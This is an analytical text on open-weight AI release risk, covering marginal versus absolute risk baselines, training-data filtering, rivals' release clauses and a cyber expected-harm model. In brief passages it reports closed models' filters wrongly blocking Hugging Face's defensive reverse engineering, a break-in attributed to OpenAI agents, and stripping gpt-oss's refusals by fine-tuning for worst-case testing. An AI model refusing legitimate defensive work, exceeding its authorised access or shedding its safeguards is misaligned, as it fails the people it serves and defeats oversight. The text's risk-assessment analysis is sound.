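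An assessor should compare open weights with the hosted service as it works in practice. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was available through an API before Moonshot published the weights. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*, reported that British and American government testers had found that the model's safeguards could not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations. If the hosted version already helped attackers, publishing the weights removed less protection than the table suggests. In that case, Moonshot mainly gave up the chance to repair the safeguards, ban attackers or withdraw the model.

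### Five properties of open weights

Kapoor and colleagues identify five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: broader access, greater customisability, local use, no way to recall a released model and no way to monitor its use. Each property has a benefit and a risk, and the two are hard to separate because both come from the same freedom.

Releasing a model's weights gives access to researchers and small companies that could not get or afford a comparable closed model. It also gives access to people whom a hosting developer would turn away. Licence terms do little to keep them out, as Meta found in March 2023 after trying to restrict who could use its first LLaMA model. Skill and computing power still limit what people can do with the weights, particularly those of a very large model.

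Users who can customise a model can adapt it to a language or trade that its developer neglected, and decide for themselves what it should refuse. Some will want it to refuse nothing. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Local use lets a bank or hospital adapt a model to its own records without sharing them with another company, but it also lets an attacker keep plans just as private.

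Scientists benefit because nobody can recall an open model. Companies regularly retire closed models, and after that nobody can repeat a study that used one. A business that depends on an open model also need not worry that the supplier will withdraw it. But a dangerous open model stays in circulation too, because people can keep sharing copies even if the developer and the main download sites remove the files.

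Without monitoring, users don't have to trust a company's rules on storing and using their data, which are not always clear, but misuse can go unseen. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers struggle to track where open models spread and what people do with them. A lack of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that open weights are safe, and critics also have difficulty showing how much harm open weights have done.

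Some monitoring of open models remains possible. Many companies rent out computers with these models already installed, and they know which models they are running. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with these hosts to monitor or moderate use. This would probably catch careless users more often than determined ones, who can run the models on their own machines.

Open weights can also make closed models less safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use an open model to look for weaknesses in similar closed models. This is harder to do on the closed models themselves, where the provider can monitor the attempts.

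### The case for open weights

Outsiders, including regulators and civil society groups, can check a developer's claims about an open model without asking the developer's permission. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists bugs, biases and gaps between claimed and actual behaviour among the things they can look for. With a closed model, outsiders often have to rely on the developer's own tests, as they mostly do for the filters on Fable 5.1.

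Some research is impossible without the weights. Studying how a model works inside requires access to its parameters and internal activity, which an API doesn't normally provide. When DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, for example, independent researchers could study the safety of a system close to the best available. A closed model's safeguards can also hinder legitimate research. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of researchers who wanted to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, and needed a model without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the output they were studying.

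If a few companies supply the models behind search engines, office software and public services, they decide what those models may output, and everyone else has to accept it. Open weights let other organisations make different choices and build competing products, and may also make society less fragile. Kapoor and colleagues compare dependence on a few models with dependence on a few processor designs, which left huge numbers of computers exposed when researchers found the Meltdown and Spectre flaws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that keeping some models closed could seriously hinder open science or concentrate power.

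Keeping a model's weights closed can also have effects that are hard to undo, contrary to the claim that only open release is irreversible. A developer can always publish the weights later, but by then competitors may have gone out of business and governments may depend on a single supplier. These effects build up more slowly than those of open release, which leaves more time to act.

Defenders may also need models that no company can restrict. Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in by OpenAI agents with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards wrongly flagged the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, CBS News reported. In a letter in July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged the risks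 but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Some signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run these models. Anthropic, which did not sign, also has a commercial interest because it sells access to closed models.

Verified access could have solved Hugging Face's problem if it had been in place and quick enough. But a victim in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply, and some organisations will never be on a developer's list. This is a serious argument for having capable open models, though not for making every model open.

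The benefits of open models also have limits. Researchers can't reproduce a model's training from the weights alone, and they also need the training data to trace the source of a bias. Developers of open models usually don't receive the feedback and usage records that help developers of closed models improve theirs. An open model may also go unaudited, even though anyone can audit it.

Developers often do too little testing. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met the first four of the evaluation approaches they had proposed for open weights, and most met none. An adequate test has to cover what the model could do after hostile users alter it, because some will. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in *Estimating worst case frontier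 risks of open weight LLMs*, so it is feasible, at least for a large company.

For most models, the case for open release seems stronger than the case against it. Helping with translation, office work and most scientific research has large benefits and little prospect of catastrophe. The case for open release is weaker when a model would substantially help many people cause an epidemic. Researchers and businesses could get most of the same benefits from other open models, and nobody could withdraw the dangerous model if releasing it turned out to be a mistake.

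### RAND's study of open-weight models and biology

A team at RAND, an American research institute, tested several open-weight models for biological risk. In an interview on RAND's website, Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, said the team found the models' capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The team also found that removing the models' safeguards was easy and cheap enough for many capable actors. The interview does not include the models' names or scores, so it is unclear how small the gap was or which tasks the team used.

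Guerra described getting information as one small step on a long pathway to an attack, and she did not conclude that someone with such a model could carry one out. She also said that testing the risk from beginning to end is very hard, so researchers have to rely on snapshots of parts of the pathway.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested models from one point in time. Participants used closed models with the filters switched off, which is roughly what an open model of similar ability would offer after someone had removed its safeguards. If open models have now caught up with those closed ones, a complete beginner would probably gain little from them in the laboratory. This result is much less reassuring about people with some training, or about the stronger open models that will follow.

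RAND's findings therefore weaken one defence of open release but do not prove that open release is dangerous. A developer cannot cite its open model's refusals as a reason to expect little misuse. It has to show that the model would not help an attacker enough even without refusals, or that other obstacles would stop the attacker.

Some of those obstacles do not depend on the release modality. RAND (2026) announced a strategy of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Four of them can work against someone who runs an open model on a private computer: early warning, tracing an attack to its source, responding quickly to an outbreak, and better screening of products and customers to keep biological materials from people who would misuse them. Another measure, real-time monitoring of model use, requires a provider that hosts the model.

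The strategy also distinguishes attackers by their resources. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual, but a state programme can work around such barriers, and the threat of detection may deter it more. Restricting the release modality should therefore hinder individuals and small groups most. A state might be able to steal a closed model or train its own.

Guerra would like safeguards that resist tampering, but she is not sure anyone will ever achieve them. She adds that closed models can also be tampered with, so no single measure is enough under either form of release.

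### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A model that refuses to answer a question may still contain the information needed to answer it. Developers can instead try to keep dangerous information out of the model by removing it from the training data. Models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first phase of training on trillions of pieces of text, and that knowledge is difficult to remove afterwards. Filtering the data is particularly useful for open weights because the protection is in the model itself, and users cannot simply switch it off.

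O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering material related to biological threats out of pretraining data in several stages. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, this greatly reduced what the models knew about such topics and protected them more durably against later attempts to add harmful abilities. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, so the extra computation would be a weak reason to skip it. O'Brien is also an author of the review, but it cites separate work by Chen and colleagues (2025) that also reduced models' knowledge of biological risks.

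Other attempts have gone less well. Wallace and colleagues (2025) found that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. The reason is unclear because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they spent on the filter. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well on narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxicity and compliance with harmful requests.

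Filtering training data is harder for cybersecurity than for biology. A developer can leave out much of virology and still have a good general assistant, though a worse one for virologists. But attackers and defenders of networks need much the same knowledge, and a lot of it is ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely mixed with useful ones. For now, filtering probably can't make a strong coding model safe to publish.

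Even in biology, filters make mistakes. The one in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents, and any filter may miss dangerous ones, especially in languages its designers tested less. Larger models may need more thorough filtering because they can learn more from the few dangerous documents that remain. They might also work out dangerous facts from harmless text. A developer may discover such a failure only after months of training and then have to start again.

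A filtered model may still be able to explain and apply the missing documents if a user supplies them or connects it to a search engine that finds them. Filtering hinders a beginner who doesn't know what to look for more than a specialist who already has the papers.

In the made-up biological attack from the previous section, strong help with information gave the attacker a 1 in 500 chance of success. If filtering held the chance of completing the information stage to 0.5 instead of 0.8, the overall chance would be 1 in 800. That is a worthwhile reduction, but it would disappear if the attacker could get the withheld help from another model.

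Researchers are also trying to protect weights after training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a method for open models that work with genetic sequences. The method makes restricted virology abilities harder to recover, while the model initially behaves as before. Casper and colleagues expect that enough effort can undo any such protection, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult, which may stop an amateur.

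A developer can give different users different versions of a model. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents perform biological tasks, discusses a proposal to leave the most sensitive abilities out of widely available models, especially open ones, and keep them for accredited researchers. It suggests that this tiered access could suit designing DNA fragments and controlling laboratory robots, but that developers should limit everyone's access to help with evading the screening of DNA orders. Filtering the training data would fit this plan well, because a developer could publish a model trained without the sensitive data and host a more complete one for researchers whose identity it has checked.

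A developer can also delay the irreversible step of publishing the weights by first giving people partial access, so that it can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects a simple choice between open and closed, and Casper and colleagues recommend more work on this kind of staged deployment. How much the developer learns depends on the domain. A few months of hosted access would probably reveal a good deal about cyber misuse but might reveal nothing about biological attacks, which are far rarer.

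## Choosing the baseline for marginal risk

A developer can't say how much risk a release would add until it decides what to compare the release with, even if it knows what its model can do and who could use it under each release modality. A model that would have caused alarm in 2021 may add very little risk once anyone can download three others like it. That is reassuring only if the other three were safe enough to publish.

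### Six steps, applied to finding software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. In February 2024, they applied these steps to two cases, one of which was the use of AI to search software for security flaws automatically.

1. Identify the threat. The assessor describes the misuse, how it would work and who would attempt it. In this case, individual hackers, small groups or states look for flaws in other people's software.
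2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. They also run the same search tools on their own code and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer for this purpose, because a provider can't easily tell whether a customer who is looking for flaws is an attacker.
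5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Language models had already helped a popular fuzzing tool test more code, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

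They concluded that open models added little risk of this kind. In their other case, fake sexual images of real people, they found that open models added substantial risk. Users can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and the obvious defences looked weak. The framework can therefore support either side of the debate, which is a strength.

The conclusion about software flaws is now out of date, mainly because of the sixth step. AISI's tests in 2026 showed models taking over simulated company networks, so assessors can no longer safely assume that better models leave the balance roughly as it was. Those tests covered whole attacks, which Kapoor and colleagues would want assessed separately from the search for flaws. Even so, an assessor repeating the exercise today could not reuse the old answers to steps four and six.

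The framework is also not enough for a developer to decide whether to release a model. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, leaves out what people lose when a developer withholds a model, and covers only the kinds of harm that someone has already thought of.

### What the 2024 survey found missing

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse: spear-phishing (scam messages tailored to one person), cyberattack, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. Four of them, on phishing, cyberattack, disinformation and biology, offered no evidence of marginal risk. On their own, the studies could not show that open models had made society less safe, though this did not make them wrong.

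Researchers have since filled some of the gaps, notably through the two biology trials with novices and AISI's and NIST's cyber tests of open and closed models.

The biology trials compared people who had models with people who had none, so they provide little evidence of what one more model adds. The cyber tests compared models with each other but did not measure how much a human attacker gains. An ideal study for a release decision would give one group the new model and another group the best model already available, then compare how far each group got. None of the studies above did this. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, still finds that most evaluations fail to compare models systematically with existing tools.

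### NTIA's three conditions

NTIA adopted the idea in its 2024 report on open weights, partly to avoid restricting open models more harshly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for models with public weights than for comparable closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from smaller models and from other technology, such as search engines. And it had to come from future releases and exceed the risk from existing open models, because a restriction can do little about weights already in circulation.

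The definition is narrow because a risk has to meet all three conditions. If an open model helps a forger exactly as much as a closed one does, that help does not count, however large it is. The conditions make sense for NTIA's purpose, which was to decide which rules should apply to open models in particular, but they would be a poor test of whether a model is safe.

NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction may emerge only after a model is released.

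### One model against four baselines

Developers don't agree on what to compare a model with. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its "High" threshold for biology on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021.

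The table uses invented success rates to show how much the choice of baseline can matter. Each rate is the number of successes per 1,000 attempts at some harmful project by people with basic training. With the new model, 40 attempts in 1,000 succeed.

| Baseline | Successes without the new model | Successes the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only books and web search | 10 | 30 |
| The tools of 2021 | 12 | 28 |
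| Closed models on sale, with working safeguards | 25 | 15 |
| Open models anyone can already download | 38 | 2 |

A company could truthfully publish that the model quadruples the success rate, using the first baseline, or that it raises the rate by about 5%, using the last.

The first two rows are close because the AI of 2021 was little help with such work. The larger difference is between baselines that include modern AI and those that don't, which *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls post-AI and pre-AI. Its review found that developers' safety policies do not consistently state which kind they use.

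The third row depends on the closed models' safeguards. If attackers could easily get past them, the closed models might already give 45 successes, and a determined attacker would gain nothing from the new release. Kapoor and colleagues advise assessors to check how well a closed model's safeguards work before treating that model as the safe alternative.

An attacker will presumably use the best tool he knows about, so the last row comes closest to what this release would change, but it is also the hardest to measure. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 420 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10 and 40 successes per 1,000. It would need about 147,000 in each group to detect the difference between 38 and 40. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 in each. A claim that a model adds almost nothing to existing open models will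 therefore nearly always depend on written tests and judgement.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI made a claim of this kind in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become in the hands of an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They tested this by taking the steps such an attacker might take.

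The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little damage to its other abilities. Next they trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on hacking exercises. They compared these versions with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both domains.

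In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how and lower on the other internal tests. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but often by a small margin. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on practical know-how and was slightly better than DeepSeek at spotting errors in laboratory protocols. It had a clear lead over the other open models on a test of troubleshooting experiments. In outside tests by SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek with browsing.

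In cybersecurity, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. None of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. That finding was reassuring in 2025 but has little bearing on the models of late 2026.

These results supported the release on absolute risk, because the altered model stayed below a closed model that was itself below High, and on marginal risk, because other open models were already nearly as capable. Wallace and colleagues say that the findings contributed to the decision to release, but that their paper did not by itself settle how risky the release was.

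The original paper concludes that releasing gpt-oss may add some new capability in biology but does not significantly advance what the best models can do. A later account, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports only the first part of this conclusion. It also puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model on practical know-how, while the original paper puts the altered version one point ahead. The two figures may refer to different versions of gpt-oss.

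Wallace and colleagues were assessing their own employer's product, and their comparison has biases in both directions. They did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably overstated the gap between gpt-oss and the others. But their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

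OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do little to intervene after publishing the weights. But the inability to recall a model could equally be a reason to give absolute risk more weight, since the model will still be in circulation when the marginal-risk comparison is out of date. Wallace and colleagues partly accept this. They warn that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without a clear jump in any one release, and they ask developers to consider absolute risk as well.

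### The gap between closed and open models as time for defenders

The third and fourth baselines differ partly because open models lag behind closed ones. During that lag, defenders can use a capability that attackers can't yet run without supervision. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites an older estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the general lag is six months to a year. AISI's more recent estimate for cyber tasks is four to seven months.

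How much a few months help defenders depends on how fast they work. Suppose a new closed model lets companies find many old flaws in their systems, and a well-run company fixes half of those remaining every two months (an invented rate). It has a quarter of them left after four months and only 9% after seven. A company that needs a year to fix half still has 79% after four months and 67% after seven. The length of the gap matters a great deal for the first company, but the second is badly exposed either way.

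The gap helps less in biology, where developing a vaccine, even quickly, would probably take longer than the gap lasts. Defenders could use the time to prepare, for example by improving the screening of DNA orders, but they could not rely on responding after an outbreak had begun.

The time is also wasted if the closed developer doesn't give defenders access at the start, or if attackers get past the closed model's safeguards. In either case, defenders get a shorter head start than the full gap.

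An open release that matches the best closed model eliminates the gap between open and closed models. For that reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves its most demanding tests, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open releases that exceed the closed frontier. A model that only equals last month's open models leaves the gap almost unchanged.

A developer can also measure marginal risk by how much sooner its release makes a capability openly available. Suppose that open access to the capability leads to 12 extra successful attacks a year, and that a rival would publish an equivalent model in four months anyway. The release then adds four attacks, because any after that would have happened without it. This argument is fair if the developer is right about its rival, but the rival may be planning its own release on the assumption that this developer will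 go first.

### How small steps add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a level of risk nobody would have agreed to. Suppose developers consider a release acceptable if it raises attackers' success rate by no more than 10% over the best model already available. The table uses invented figures, starting from the 10 successes per 1,000 attempts without AI and raising the rate by the full 10% with each release.

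| Release | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Increase over the previous release | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5th | 16.1 | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 25.9 | 10% | 159% |
| 20th | 67.3 | 10% | 573% |
| 24th | 98.5 | 10% | 885% |

Every release passes the test, but after 24 of them attackers succeed almost ten times as often as they did without AI. If the industry released one such model a month, this would take two years. Each developer could truthfully defend its release by citing the previous one.

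A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that developers can get around the test by releasing models in smaller steps. A company whose new model would raise the success rate by 21% could instead release two models in a row, each raising it by 10%. Increases from different developers also add up, so if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

One commenter replied that this kind of sum misjudges what each developer contributes, and gave a deliberately extreme example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making it safe. The probability of disaster is 89.28% with all three and 86.4% with two, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points. The arithmetic is right, but it also supports the objection, because any of the three could call itself the third. If all of them did, their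 marginal risks would add up to 8.64 percentage points, less than a tenth of the total risk of disaster.

Marginal analysis is still useful despite this objection, because a developer that withholds a model no better than those already available gives up the benefits and prevents almost nothing. But it is a mistake to apply the answer for one release to the whole series. Analysts can compare a model with the last release to see what one company can change today, and with a fixed point in the past to see how far the industry has moved.

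### Clauses on rivals' releases

Some developers have written the moving baseline into their safety policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published policies in October 2025 explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors' models.

Anthropic's policy at that time allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind's policy allowed weaker security for a model if its abilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker protection. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model".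 Taken literally, this would mean that if two models could each enable the same catastrophe, neither would be critical.

OpenAI attached the most conditions to relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival's release. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it must rigorously confirm that the rival has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

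There is a good case for such clauses. Safeguards cost money and block some legitimate work. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, strict filters mostly inconvenience honest users, who may move to the less careful company. Google DeepMind adds that some protections do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. And a company under enough pressure could abandon a policy that never allowed for what rivals do.

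It is hard to know when the conditions hold. Williams and colleagues point out that a company would have to judge the rival's capabilities and safeguards, and the effect on total risk. Companies struggle to assess even their own models, and they often keep their safeguards secret. A company that wants to relax its rules also has a motive to overrate the rival model's capabilities and underrate its safeguards.

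Even a correct comparison with a rival's model may not show that total risk stays the same. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold. Accidental harm can also increase. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms more people because more people are exposed. Courts in some countries might also reject the excuse that a rival's model already posed the same risk. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker exposed to asbestos at several mines, where each owner could say that the others would have made him ill anyway.

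OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival could still allow a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's filters blocked 95% of harmful requests and the rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could lower its rate to 55% and keep the promise. Preventing this would depend on OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully rise. Outsiders could check that condition only if the policy defined "meaningfully".

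These clauses seem most defensible when the rival has published open weights. Anyone can test such a model, and its release can't be undone, so it changes the baseline permanently. A rival's closed model is a much weaker justification, since its owner might fix the safeguards soon afterwards.

OpenAI may change or drop its clause. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but in August Constantin (2026) reported, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards. A company can therefore choose to be stricter than its competitors. The clause would be tested if a rival released a comparable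 model first and took OpenAI's customers.

### An absolute limit beside the marginal one

The proposed remedy is to keep the marginal test and add a limit on total risk. Suppose society would tolerate at most 20 successes per 1,000 attempts in the invented sequence of releases. The seventh release brings the rate to 19.5 and passes. The eighth would bring it to 21.4 and fails, although it is no bigger a step than the others.

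Other industries set absolute limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US rule that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Some rules also use existing systems as a baseline. European transport rules, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. But Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

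AI developers mostly use capability thresholds rather than numerical limits on risk. These thresholds specify what a model can do, but not how likely harm is or how bad it would be. Replacing them with numerical limits would be difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes in its second update that developers lack clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk and linking capabilities to them. Catastrophic misuse of AI is also too rare to provide a record comparable to the one engineers get from testing aircraft parts and counting flight-hours.

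A limit on total risk also needs someone to enforce it. An aviation rule applies to one aircraft at a time, but the risk from misuse depends on every model in circulation. The developer of the eighth model could reasonably complain that it was being restricted because of risk the first seven had added. If those seven are open, the limit can only stop further increases. To bring the total down, society would have to make attacks harder. If better screening of DNA orders halved the success rate, the total would fall from 19.5 to about 10 per 1,000, and the limit would allow more releases.

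Until someone can calculate such a limit, a fixed baseline can partly substitute for it. OpenAI's threshold for biology already uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and these do not improve when a competitor releases a new model. However, its clause on rivals lets the safeguards triggered by this threshold depend on a baseline that changes as competitors release models. A developer could report how much each new model helps compared with both the tools of 2021 and the latest rival model. It could also agree in advance that, above a stated level of help compared with 2021, a small difference from the latest rival would no longer be enough to justify publishing the weights.

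## Combining domain and release modality in one estimate

A developer has to combine its judgements about what its model could help attackers do, which attackers could use it under each release modality, and what help they already have. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which Wilber Sean Anterola and three colleagues published in July 2026, tries to do this for cyberattacks by estimating how much harm one model would add in a year under five forms of release.

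The authors acknowledge that most of the inputs are guesses. But they publish nearly all of them, so anyone who disagrees with one can replace it and see how much the answer changes.

### Expected harm

The calculation divides cyberattacks into ten attack pathways, such as ransomware attacks on large companies. For each pathway,

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between expected harm with AI and without it, summed over the pathways:

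added harm = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 marks values with AI, and 0 marks the baseline without it. AI can raise any of the three factors. An assessor can work out P from a chain of stages or take it from a test of the whole attack.

### The exposure scalar

The release modality enters the calculation through one number, the exposure scalar s. It expresses AI-enabled harm under one form of release as a multiple of the harm under a public API, which counts as 1. A scalar of 0.5 means half as much harm, and 2 means twice as much. It has five factors:

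s = A × C × T × D + L

The authors name these factors without explaining them at length, but the meaning is fairly clear:

- A, actor access, is the share of would-be attackers who can get to the model.
- C, capability retention, is how much of the model's dangerous ability they can use once they have access, given its refusals and filters.
- T, throughput, is how much work they can get out of it, given any limits on use.
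- D, detection failure, is the chance that the developer does not notice and stop them.
- L, leakage, is exposure that gets around all these controls, for example through stolen weights.

All five are relative to a public API, so they can exceed 1. For example, D is higher for a downloaded model than for a hosted one, because users who download a model face no monitoring.

The scalar also depends on the attacker. The paper sorts attackers into five tiers, from low-skill criminals in tier 1 to states in tier 5, and assigns each tier a scalar for each form of release. It uses "trusted API" to mean verified access.

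| Form of release | Tier 1: low-skill criminals | Tier 2: fraudsters and small ransomware crews | Tier 3: organised intruders | Tier 4: elite intruders | Tier 5: states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Public API | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Verified access | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Internal use only | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

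For verified access, the authors put A at 0.01 for low-skill criminals, who rarely pass an identity check, and near 1 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. They don't publish the other factors. If leakage is negligible, C × T × D must be about 0.1 for low-skill criminals, since 0.01 × 0.1 gives the scalar of 0.001. For example, an attacker who gained access might keep all of the model's ability (C = 1), do half as much work with it (T = 0.5) and escape detection one time in five (D = 0.2).

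### Ten pathways and 67.9 billion dollars

The paper applies the formula to a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The authors then divide this sum among the ten pathways and estimate how much AI would add to each under a public API.

| Tier | Pathway | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Share of extra attempts that succeed | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
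|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.20 billion |
| 1 | Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.20 billion |
| 2 | Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.00 billion |
| 2 | Ransomware against small firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| 3 | Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.00 billion |
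| 3 | Data theft and extortion | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.00 billion |
| 4 | Unknown flaws used against hardened targets | 2,500 | 5% | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
| 4 | Attacks through software suppliers | 700 | 5% | 1% | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
| 5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.01 billion |
| 5 | National-scale compromise | 12 | 2% | 0.1% | $10 billion | under $0.01 billion |
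| | Total | | | | | $67.90 billion |

Without AI, criminals attempt 50,000 ransomware attacks a year against large firms. AI adds 10%, or 5,000 attempts, and 60% of these succeed, which makes 3,000 more successful attacks. At $4 million each, they cost $12 billion.

The 60% is the only success rate in the table that comes from testing the model, which completed six of ten runs on AISI's simulated company network. The success rates for tiers 4 and 5 are very low because the authors assume AI would mostly draw less skilled newcomers into these difficult attacks, and that these newcomers would usually fail.

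Multiplying each tier's added harm by its scalar gives the total for each form of release. Every total is proportional to the estimate of cybercrime without AI, so the table shows the low and high ends of that estimate's range as well as the centre.

| Form of release | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
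| Public API | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Verified access | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Filters remove less than half of the harm, while verified access removes more than 99%. The figure for verified access is the sum of five products:

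| Tier | Added harm under a public API | Scalar | Added harm under verified access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $26.40 billion | 0.001 | $26.4 million |
| 2 | $23.25 billion | 0.005 | $116.3 million |
| 3 | $18.00 billion | 0.009 | $162.0 million |
| 4 | $0.24 billion | 0.045 | $10.7 million |
| 5 | $0.01 billion | 0.090 | $0.9 million |
| Total | $67.90 billion | | $316.2 million |

### The largest exposure under 1 billion dollars

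The authors compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. To find the largest exposure that stays under that amount, divide it by the harm under a public API:

s_max = 1 ÷ 67.9 = 0.0147

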